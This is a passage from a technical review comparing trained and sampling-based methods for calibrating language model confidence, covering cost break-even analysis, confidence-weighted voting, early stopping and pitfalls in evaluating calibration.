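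The model's higher accuracy on TruthfulQA probably explains the result there. Before training, the model was overconfident on all three training datasets, with ECEs of about 0.61, 0.75 and 0.41, so its accuracy on them can't have been much above 39%, 25% and 59%. Accuracy was this low partly because the researchers removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed. On TruthfulQA, an ECE of 0.10 implies an accuracy of at least 75% if the model stated its usual confidence of 0.85 or more. Training had therefore taught the model to state confidences suited to much harder questions. Removing the easy questions also made the original model look worse on the training datasets, which inflates the 0.57 improvement.

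When Steyvers and colleagues used raw agreement as the training target instead of a(s), AUROC on the training datasets hardly changed, but ECE was 0.23 to 0.40 instead of 0.04 to 0.08. The ranking therefore came from agreement, and the right/wrong labels supplied only the scale. On new topics, the ranking improved on all three datasets but the scale improved on only two, so a developer could keep the trained model and refit its scale with a few labels from the new domain.

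Training on comparisons did not improve stated confidence, and training on stated confidence did not improve comparisons. If training had improved a single internal estimate that both tasks used, training on either task should have helped the other. Training on both tasks gave the best AUROC for stated confidence on all three new datasets, but for Llama it made comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone.

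The main comparisons show that some of the training carries over. They don't show that the trained model beats its teacher signal on new topics, because they don't include agreement among ten fresh samples on the test questions.

### The same facts in another language

Models can answer a factual question less accurately when it is translated into another language. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu about capitals, countries and official languages. Accuracy dropped sharply in the languages with less training text, often several times more than the AUROC of hallucination detectors did.

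A classifier on hidden states detected errors better than two sampling methods when its training data included the test language. One trained only on English transferred poorly. The hidden states still carried information about errors in other languages, such as Bengali, but English labels were not enough to extract it. These AUROC results don't show whether any detector stayed calibrated as accuracy fell.

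### A new version of the model

When a model learns a new fact, its confidence in the answer should rise. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested whether it does, using saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B from different points in pretraining.

Testing on all questions can't show whether a method detects what a particular version of a model can answer or only recognizes hard questions, because two versions answer mostly the same questions correctly. The researchers therefore built a contrast set for each pair of versions, keeping only the questions that one version answered correctly and the other incorrectly. For the versions of Olmo 3 7B at 40% and 100% of pretraining, this left 753 of 4,960 TriviaQA questions, and the later version was right on 527 of them. A method that only recognizes hard questions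 gives both versions the same confidence on each question, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Exactly one of the two answers is right, so the original confidences p₁ and p₂ need adjusting. The first becomes

p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

Two confidences of 0.8 become 0.5 each, while 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.86 and 0.14.

The table shows AUROC for three methods. Agreement uses the model's ten most probable answers, weighted by probability, instead of random samples. The two trained methods are LoRA adapters trained on about 5,000 graded questions to state a confidence. One set was trained using only earlier model versions, and the other using the tested versions, which shows what retraining with new labels could achieve.

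| Model and dataset | Contrast set: agreement | Trained on earlier versions | Retrained | All questions: agreement | Trained on earlier versions | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.890 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.741 | 0.821 | 0.855 | 0.873 | 0.871 | 0.888 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.840 | 0.897 | 0.834 | 0.901 |
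| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.825 | 0.886 | 0.834 | 0.890 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.827 | 0.903 | 0.860 | 0.898 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.840 | 0.893 | 0.860 | 0.894 |

On the contrast sets, agreement and the older adapters both do worse than retraining, and neither is consistently better than the other. These AUROCs also overstate how well every method works, because always trusting the later version scores 0.63 to 0.78. If improvements and regressions count equally, the right answer got the higher confidence 63% to 68% of the time with agreement, 61% to 74% with the older adapters and 67% to 75% with retraining. Even with retraining, then, confidence only loosely tracks changes in what the model knows.

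On all questions, agreement beat the older adapters in every case and came within 0.015 of retraining, without using any labels. An isotonic curve fitted to earlier versions brought agreement's ECE below 0.03 on later versions in all six cases, compared with 0.03 to 0.13 for the older adapters. This held even though Olmo 3 7B's TriviaQA accuracy had risen from 58% to 66% by the end of pretraining. For trivia questions like these, agreement calibrated with an old curve is a better choice after an update than an old adapter.

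A high score on all questions is weak evidence that a method follows the model's knowledge. When Wang and colleagues copied an old model version's confidences onto the new version's answers, AUROC was 0.80 to 0.85 on all questions but exactly 0.5 on the contrast sets.

The comparison changes on a new topic, the biomedical questions of BioASQ. There, the adapters trained on earlier versions ranked answers better than agreement did in five of six cases, but had a higher ECE in all six. As in the work of Steyvers and colleagues, the ranking carried over better than the scale of the confidence scores, possibly because the models are less accurate on BioASQ than on trivia.

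Training one adapter on several versions of a model usually helped. Adapters trained on early versions can also remain useful on much later ones. One trained a tenth of the way through Olmo 3 7B's pretraining had an AUROC of 0.870 on the final version, close to the 0.885 of an adapter trained on that version. The final version's adapter reached only 0.671 on the early version. The researchers suggest that features present early in training tend to persist, while an adapter trained later may depend on features that did not exist earlier.

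A separate model that judges answers doesn't depend on the answering model's internal features, but it can lack knowledge that the answering model has. On Olmo 3 7B's contrast sets, a judge built on Qwen3-8B did about as well as retraining. On Olmo 3 32B's TriviaQA contrast set, the judge scored 0.727, compared with 0.827 for retraining.

All these versions come from single pretraining runs, so each inherits much from the one before. A commercial successor may have a different architecture, in which case an old adapter or probe won't fit it.

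### Updating the model while it is in use

Instead of hoping that old training carries over, a developer can keep training as new questions arrive. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, call their version SECL. Its teacher is P(True), adjusted by asking the same question about alternative answers, because models tend to call any answer true. The procedure has four steps:

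1. Monitor the entropy of the model's output, and start a burst of 50 training questions when it shifts.
2. For each question in the burst, compare the model's stated confidence with the original model's adjusted P(True).
3. Skip the question if the two fall into the same or neighbouring tenths of the scale.
4. Otherwise, update LoRA adapters to move the stated confidence toward the teacher's value, with a target at most 0.075 away.

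The adapters keep what they have learned from one burst to the next. Resetting them after every question raised ECE on Llama 3.2 3B from 0.050 to 0.237.

The test was a stream of 2,000 questions, with 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, in that order. SECL trained on 6% to 26% of the stream and cut the ECE of stated confidence by 56% to 78%. It needed the equivalent of 1.8 to 4.6 model passes per question, compared with 6 for the teacher.

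| Model | Original: ECE | AUROC | Teacher: ECE | AUROC | SECL: ECE | AUROC | SECL, reverse order: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.510 | 0.065 | 0.694 | 0.050 | 0.587 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.684 | 0.120 | 0.718 | 0.083 | 0.643 | 0.189 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.558 | 0.141 | 0.650 | 0.056 | 0.548 | 0.149 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.600 | 0.154 | 0.675 | 0.110 | 0.521 | 0.173 |

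The student has a lower ECE than its teacher on all four models, which Hedna and colleagues take as a sign that it generalizes beyond its training signal. But its AUROC is also lower on all four, and on three it ranks answers worse than the original model did. On Gemma and Phi, its Brier scores (0.254 and 0.251) are worse than those from always reporting the model's average accuracy as the confidence (0.250 and 0.223). Much of the gain in ECE must therefore come from bringing average confidence closer to average accuracy.

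Even the student's lower ECE depends on the order of the questions. With the four datasets in reverse order, its ECE was higher than the teacher's on every model. Order shouldn't affect the teacher, which uses the frozen model. A developer who can run the teacher's six passes would do better to use the teacher's score directly.

SECL uses no labels for its updates, but its teacher's temperature differs between models. For each model, the researchers chose the temperature with the lowest ECE among those they tried, and measuring ECE requires labels. On Llama 3.2 3B, the teacher's ECE ranged from 0.065 to 0.247 depending on the temperature.

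When SECL used agreement among ten samples as its training signal, the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B rose to 0.432. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence in the agreement scores. But those scores had an ECE of 0.093 on this model, and at an accuracy of 58%, overconfidence alone can't raise ECE above 0.42. Something in the training procedure may have failed instead. Agreement used directly had an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.587 for SECL.

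### What is known about the strongest models

Most of the evidence so far comes from open models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters. Published results for the strongest commercial models mostly cover false answers and abstention. Calibration results for these models are rare, and the test of Claude Sonnet 5 by Meyer and colleagues used only 99 trivia questions.

The broadest independent test is *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics by the company Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its main score ranges from −100 to 100. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above zero. By about April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the company's ranking with 33, and GPT-6 Astra later led with 44.

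The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, so a model can lower it by refusing nearly everything. Neither this rate nor accuracy measures calibration. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. In its newest figures, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%.

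Companies' own figures show that newer models can guess much less. In an article accompanying their paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini declined 1% of questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. It got 54% of the questions it answered wrong, compared with 76% for o4-mini, so it was fairly selective about what it declined. Even so, if a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-thinking-mini would have scored higher by declining every question.

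Longer answers also became more accurate. On ChatGPT traffic with web browsing, OpenAI found that 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the earlier o3. The number of correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so little of the improvement came from making fewer claims.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview still guessed wrong fairly often without web search. On a set of hard factual questions, it was right on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of its system card. It got the remaining 27% wrong, which is 31% of the questions it answered.

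These comparisons are between different models, so they can't separate the effect of abstention training from that of greater knowledge or better reasoning. They also don't test a confidence threshold on a model without abstention training. It is therefore still unknown whether training works better than sampling for frontier models.

A fitted scale can quickly go out of date. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the benchmark's questions right and Fable 5.2 got 79%, although the benchmark has since moved to version 1.1 and the two figures may not be fully comparable. If accuracy did rise that much, the earlier Bayes' rule correction would raise an answer's probability from 0.70 on the old curve to about 0.81.

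## The cost of samples, labels and training

If every new version of a model needs its own training run, the cost of that run is spread over only the questions the system answers before the next version arrives. Sampling needs no training run, but it adds to the cost of every question. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how many questions the system answers between versions.

| Cost | When it arises | Example |
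|---|---|---|
| Extra samples | Every question | Ten answers instead of one |
| Longer reasoning | Every question | RLCR's written analysis of its uncertainty |
| Grouping answers by meaning | Every question | Calls to a second model that compares the answers |
| Labels | Once, and again for new topics | EliCal's 20,000 grades for 1,000 questions |
| Training run | Once | About 2.1 million generated answers for C3RL |
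| Retraining or refitting | Every new model version | New adapters, a new probe or a new rescaling curve |

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) gives costs for the first row. At May 2026 prices, ten samples from Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about 2 cents per medical exam question, while a system that combined four samples with several further checks cost 1.1 cents. Most of that system's cost came from writing out the reasoning rather than from the checks (70% to 88% across all the models and datasets tested).

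### When training pays for itself

Let C be the cost of training, c the cost of one generation and N the number of samples that the training-free method draws. If the trained model needs only one generation, it saves (N − 1)c on each question. Training then breaks even after

C / ((N − 1)c) questions

C3RL, the reinforcement learning method that rewards confidence on the correct side of a midpoint, gives a realistic value for C. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 106,000 questions before training, then ran 103 training steps with 10,240 answers each, for a total of about 2.1 million generations. Training that uses two million generations breaks even with sampling ten answers per question after 2,000,000 / 9 ≈ 222,000 questions. A service would take more than seven months to reach that number at 1,000 questions a day, and just over two days at 100,000 a day.

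The break-even point depends heavily on N, the number of samples the training-free method draws per question. If N is two, the same training breaks even only after two million questions. If the method needs a single generation, as token probability does, N − 1 is zero, so training saves no generations and is worthwhile only if it produces better confidence estimates or better answers.

For methods that train a model on the agreement among its own samples, drawing N samples for each of M training questions costs MNc. Compared with drawing N samples for every user question, this breaks even after M × N/(N − 1) user questions, slightly more than M. EliCal's first stage, with 20 samples for each of 568,000 questions, would need about 598,000 user questions to break even. Probe-SD, with 20 responses to each of 15,000 questions, would need fewer than 16,000. Neither figure includes the cost of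 fine-tuning.

The formula also omits the cost of labels. Suppose a developer pays $1 each for 1,000 labels. If ten samples cost 2 cents, the nine extra samples for each question cost about 1.8 cents, so the labels cost as much as the extra sampling for about 55,000 questions. But a developer who samples may also want labels, to fit a rescaling curve or set a threshold, so only the additional labels needed for training are an extra cost of training.

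A trained model may also write longer outputs. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' RLCR model wrote an average of 249 tokens per question, compared with 92 for the RLVR model. Ten RLVR answers therefore use 3.7 times as many tokens as one RLCR answer, instead of ten times as many. Leaving out the analysis of uncertainty cut RLCR's output to 113 tokens but worsened its calibration.

Finally, some developers already have another reason to draw samples or train the model. If a system draws ten samples for a majority vote anyway, measuring their agreement adds almost no expense, and training saves money only if it makes the vote unnecessary. For a developer who already plans to run RLVR for accuracy, the only extra expense is adding a confidence reward.

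### Spending the tokens on reasoning

Instead of drawing more samples, a model can use the same number of tokens to reason longer before it answers. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, compared the two approaches on 270 questions with DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model. For semantic entropy, they sampled ten short answers without reasoning. For stated confidence, they controlled reasoning length by cutting the reasoning off at a limit or adding "Wait" to make the model continue.

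| Method | Factual: tokens | Accuracy | AUROC | Mathematics: tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, with reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 177 | 47% | 0.89 | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

Across all questions, semantic entropy used about 14 times as many tokens as stated confidence without reasoning. When the model could use about as many tokens for reasoning, semantic entropy's lead in AUROC on factual questions shrank from 0.23 to 0.05, which is within the margins of error. On mathematics, the lead shrank only from 0.27 to 0.13, and stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens to come close to semantic entropy. But reasoning also doubled the model's accuracy on mathematics, which may matter more than the difference in AUROC.

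The token counts leave out the calls to GPT-4o-mini that grouped the ten answers by meaning. Because each answer is only about 20 tokens long, those calls could be a large part of the total cost.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no internal confidence to report until it has written out the alternatives. Their evidence is that a second model reading only the reasoning predicted errors almost as well (AUROC 0.841) as the first model's own confidence did (0.851). However, Phillips and colleagues predicted errors in other models by using probes on hidden states recorded before the answer began. Some of the information may therefore exist before any reasoning, even if it doesn't appear in the model's output.

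Longer reasoning can also make calibration worse. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned. From the shortest to the longest reasoning setting, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals average confidence, so both models became surer of their errors. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, and longer reasoning made the models more overconfident. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), calibration was worst at moderate reasoning lengths and improved at longer ones.

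These results don't necessarily contradict those of Podolak and Verma, who measured AUROC. Reasoning can improve the ranking of answers while making all the confidences too high, and a rescaling curve can correct this overconfidence.

### Combining stated confidence with agreement

Each sample from a reasoning model takes a lot of compute, so it matters how well a few samples can estimate uncertainty. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. They compared three measures: agreement among the samples, the average stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer, and the unweighted average of the two. The table shows AUROC by number of samples.

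| Tasks | Signal | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3) | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Both | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering (8) | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Both | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other (6) | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
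| | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Both | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

On average, combining agreement and stated confidence over two samples did better than using either signal alone over eight. One likely reason is that agreement between two samples can only be 1 or 0.5, which leaves many ties between right and wrong answers, and stated confidence breaks those ties. The weighting of the two signals hardly mattered, so a developer doesn't need labels to tune it.

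The lead in mathematics is less impressive on individual tasks. On each of the three, combining both signals with two samples only roughly matched the better single signal with eight. Agreement was the better signal on competition problems and stated confidence was better on the other two tasks, so combining them avoids having to know in advance which will work better.

Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from combining stated confidence with agreement across samples on 100 trivia questions. For the two commercial models they tested, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three extra samples had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. In four of the first model's nine errors, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer, so by the earlier bound of 1 − c/2, the AUROC for agreement could not have exceeded 0.78. These figures are rough because there were so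 few errors, but extra samples may add little when stated confidence is already this good.

### Votes weighted by confidence

Confidence can also make a majority vote cheaper. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give each sampled answer a weight based on its confidence cᵢ:

weight of sample i = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T)

The answer with the largest total weight wins. A high T makes all the weights nearly equal, which gives an ordinary vote, while a very low T selects the most confident sample. In the earlier babysitting problem, three samples gave $12 and two gave the correct answer, $10. If each correct sample had a weight of 0.3 and each wrong one 0.13, $10 would win by 0.6 to 0.39.

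Across nine models and four datasets, ten samples weighted by P(True) were as accurate as an ordinary vote over 18.6 samples, a 46% reduction. The confidence check added only about 20 tokens per sample. The reduction was large even though accuracy improved by only about 1% in relative terms, because extra votes add little once there are several. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), going from one sample to 16 raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 90.1% to 93.4%, while the tokens per question rose from 285 to 4,560. The weighted vote is not strictly training-free, since Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T on a tenth of the labelled questions. Without the step that uses T, the reduction in samples was 32%.

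The best-calibrated confidence was the least useful for voting. When the models rated each answer as 0 or 1, the saving with ten samples was only 10%, even though ECE after temperature scaling was 0.005, compared with 0.030 for P(True). This is because a vote compares answers to the same question. A model that gives every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05 may be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't favour one answer over another. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, P(True) scored the right one higher 62.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the 0-or-1 rating.

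Training for calibration may therefore do little to improve voting accuracy. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, trained three models to predict a mixture of agreement and P(True). This cut Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on a counting task from 0.724 to 0.058. They then weighted votes over the same 16 responses by confidence from either the trained or the original model. Using the trained model's confidence raised accuracy by 0 to 0.6 points in nine comparisons. Such small differences hardly support their conclusion that calibration is necessary.

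With Damani and colleagues' RLCR model, weighting votes by stated confidence also beat both choosing the single most confident answer and weighting votes by token probability. Averaging the confidences from several analyses of one fixed answer improved the Brier score only modestly, because the confidences were mostly similar.

### Stopping early

A system can also save samples by stopping once the answer seems settled. Yang and colleagues use C3RL's stated confidence, from 1 to 10, to decide when:

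1. For each distinct answer, add up the stated confidences and divide by 10.
2. Call the largest total c₁ and the second largest c₂.
3. Compute P = ∫₀^½ x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx / ∫₀^1 x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx.
4. Stop if P reaches a threshold or the samples run out. Otherwise, continue sampling.

P is the estimated chance that the leading answer would stay ahead of the runner-up over many more samples. Three matching answers, each with a confidence of 10, give P = 0.94, while three with a confidence of 5 give 0.82. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would stop sampling in the first case and continue in the second. If every confidence were 10, the rule would be the same as an older one that only counts answers.

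Yang and colleagues set the thresholds so that each rule matched the accuracy of a 64-sample vote. The table shows the average number of samples each rule needed with the C3RL model.

| Questions | Fixed vote | Stopping on counts | Stopping on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 64 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| Other text benchmarks | 64 | 12.9 | 5.2 |
| Benchmarks with images | 64 | 15.2 | 7.1 |

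The headline 12.3-fold saving is relative to the fixed vote on the other text benchmarks. Counting answers alone saves a factor of 5 there, and using confidence adds a factor of 2.5. On questions from the training sources, confidence adds only a factor of 1.3. The untrained model gained little from using its stated confidence this way, so training made a difference here, unlike in the weighted votes.

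Other signals from untrained models can reduce the number of samples somewhat. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) used token probabilities to decide when to stop sampling. Averaged over five benchmarks, this cut the number of samples from 16 to 6.7 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. A rule based on counts alone needed 8.6 samples for about the same accuracy. On GPQA, where confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, the method still needed about 12 samples and lost two points. With early stopping, N in the break-even formula becomes the average number of samples. At 6.7 samples, training equivalent to two million generations needs about 351,000 questions to break even.

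Early stopping saves computation but can make users wait longer. *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (2025) points out that waiting time grows with each batch, whereas an ordinary vote can generate all its samples at once. Aghazadeh and colleagues report that the average time per question fell from 46 to 24 seconds, but this assumes that the ordinary vote generates its 16 samples one after another. With enough hardware, generating those samples in parallel might take about 3 seconds. Yang and colleagues compromise by calculating the smallest number of further samples that could settle the vote and generating them together.

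## How to design a fair comparison

A break-even calculation assumes that the trained method's confidence is as good as the agreement it replaces. Many published comparisons can't show this, because the two methods also differ in accuracy, access to labels or how carefully the researchers tuned them.

### Models with different accuracy

Suppose two models state a confidence of 0.95 for every answer. One gets 60% right and has an ECE of 0.35, while the other gets 90% right and has an ECE of 0.05. Neither model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, yet the second looks better calibrated. Its Brier score is also lower (0.093 versus 0.363). Training that raises accuracy can therefore improve both measures without changing how the model states confidence.

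Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, prove a more general version. Take two models that are overconfident at every level and have the same distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong ones. The less accurate model's ECE is higher by

(difference in accuracy) × (1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

where μ₁ is the average confidence in right answers and μ₀ the average in wrong ones. To separate calibration from accuracy, they propose ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation), which compares two models in three ways:

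- **Instance-aligned:** keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- **Distribution-aligned:** keep every answer, but reweight the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. To bring 90% down to 60%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.67 and each wrong one a weight of 4.
- **Candidate-aligned:** have both models rate both models' answers.

The study compared small models with large ones, and models with more and less reasoning, across 120 combinations of model pair, dataset and confidence method. All three views agreed with raw ECE about which model was better calibrated in only 28.3% of these combinations, and all three reversed the ranking in 10%. Reversals were much more common when accuracy differed by more than 10 points, but they did not increase steadily with the size of the gap.

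A reversal doesn't prove that the raw ranking was wrong, however. Suppose one model gets 90% right and always states 0.9, while another gets 60% right and always states 0.7. The first has an ECE of 0 and the second 0.1. Reweighting the first model's answers to 60% accuracy raises its ECE to 0.3, so it looks worse, even though its confidence matched its accuracy on the answers it gave. The distribution-aligned view assumes that a model would state the same confidence if it were less accurate. It is a useful check on whether accuracy could explain a gap, but a poor replacement for ECE. The candidate-aligned view is the most useful for judging training because the original and trained models rate the same answers.

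### Labels or tuning for one side only

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reduced a model's overconfidence by intervening on its internal components. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the intervention lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence from 0.568 to about 0.02. Platt scaling fitted to half the questions brought it to 0.008. Without the Platt scaling control, the intervention would seem to be the only way to get an error this low.

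Rescaling only the untrained models would be just as unfair. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) rescaled all seven of its models with labels from the test domain. Smoothed ECE fell by a factor of 5.1 to 10.9 for the four untrained models, but only 1.3 to 3.1 for the three trained models, which had started out better calibrated. After rescaling, GPT-5.6-sol's calibration error was close to that of two trained models (0.024 against 0.017 and 0.021, with overlapping intervals). One trained classifier still had the best Brier score, at 0.171 against 0.200 for Claude Opus 5, and those intervals did not overlap. Rescaling thus removed most of the trained models' apparent advantage in calibration, but training had also improved how well the classifier separated the outcomes.

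*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that describe other models' activations. When the methods could use labels, nearly all of them reached a low ECE, so only AUROC still distinguished them.

A sampling baseline needs the same care. The C3RL experiments, for example, included neither rescaled agreement nor agreement from a trained model. If a trained method gets 1,000 labels, the developer should also be able to use them to choose the baseline's prompt, temperature, number of samples and agreement formula.

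### Too few confidence values

How software draws a curve can decide which method wins. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tested confidence estimates on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Their main measure was the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows accuracy on the remaining answers as the system rejects more of the least confident ones. Agreement among four samples can take at most four values, so its curve has only a few real points. Software fills the gaps between them with straight lines or steps.

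| Method | Qwen3-32B: lines | Steps | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.814 | 0.703 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Stated confidence, best of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.795 | 0.775 |
| Average stated confidence, four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | – | – |

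Agreement fell from first place to fourth of four on Claude, and from first to fifth of five on Qwen, when steps replaced straight lines between the points on the curve. An invented example shows why. Suppose a model gets 65% of answers right overall, and 80% of its answers have full agreement, and 70% of those are right. Rejecting the other 20% raises accuracy to 70%, but any stricter threshold rejects everything. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every answer is rejected. A straight line from 70% to 100% therefore gives agreement credit for accuracies it can't reach, and the area is 0.815. Steps hold accuracy at 70% over that stretch, which gives an area of 0.69, close to the 0.695 from rejecting tied answers at random. Token probability differs for almost every answer, so its curve has no wide gaps between points.

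Agreement also had a low AUROC on Qwen (0.573), and AUROC counts ties as half, so the curve doesn't fully explain its low score. But the test used a weak version of the method, with four samples on tasks with two to ten possible labels. The result is therefore little evidence of how well agreement would work with ten or twenty samples on open questions.

Stated confidence has the same practical problem. On one set of film reviews, Qwen stated only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. One threshold rejected 23.6% of the answers and gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. A user who wanted 98% had to use the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

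### Graders that share a method's bias

Random grading errors make methods look more alike but do not change their order. According to Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, if a grader flips each label with probability p, the measured AUROC is

AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

This holds exactly when right and wrong answers are equally common. With p = 0.1, AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66.

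Grading errors are worse when they depend on the answer, for example on its length. Many studies grade with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and count scores above a threshold such as 0.3 as correct. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the score is about 0.29, so the answer is marked wrong. Whole-answer probability penalizes length, so it gives this sentence low confidence and gets credit for detecting an error that doesn't exist.

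Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that AUROC shifts systematically when the grader and the confidence method share a bias. They also tested eight confidence methods with seven graders. Answer length alone was competitive when graders compared words or text embeddings, but it came last when language models judged the answers. The model judges agreed best with human annotators. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions was 0.852 with ROUGE-L and 0.584 with a model judge. This is a 31% drop, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity's average AUROC hardly changed.

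Researchers can also choose a grader that favours their method, even without meaning to. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable grader for each method, perplexity's share of top-three places rose from 12.5% to 44.4%. They recommend averaging results over several model judges. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's score could reach 0.04, and using four roughly halved it.

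A model judge should also be independent of the models it grades. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande et al., 2026) used GPT-4.1-nano to grade ten models, one of which was GPT-4.1-nano. The paper also fitted and tested its score on the same 500 questions, but the effect was probably small because it fitted only a reference distribution of token entropies. Testing a fine-tuned model on its own training questions could inflate its results far more. For trained methods, using a different grader from the one that made the training labels also helps, because a model can learn a grader's mistakes.

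### Cues that need no knowledge of the model

A trained detector may pick up on features that have little to do with what a model knows, the simplest being answer length. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding three more features raised this only to 0.858. But on narrow questions with short answers, length scored 0.449. Villani and colleagues' entropy score beat length in 85% of their comparisons on short-answer datasets, so how well length predicts hallucinations depends on the task. One way to control for length is to report results separately for short and long answers, as *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does.

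An answer's wording can also reveal whether it is correct. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), six features such as negation, hedging and length separated right from wrong TruthfulQA answers with an AUROC of 0.715, without using the question. This matters most when a benchmark supplies the answers. In *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a trained probe reached 0.96 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers, but only 0.62 when the tested model wrote its own answers. On HaluBench, two probes averaged 0.88 over twelve models, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT. But a text-only control reached 0.77 on the main model, so part of the probes' lead may also come from wording.

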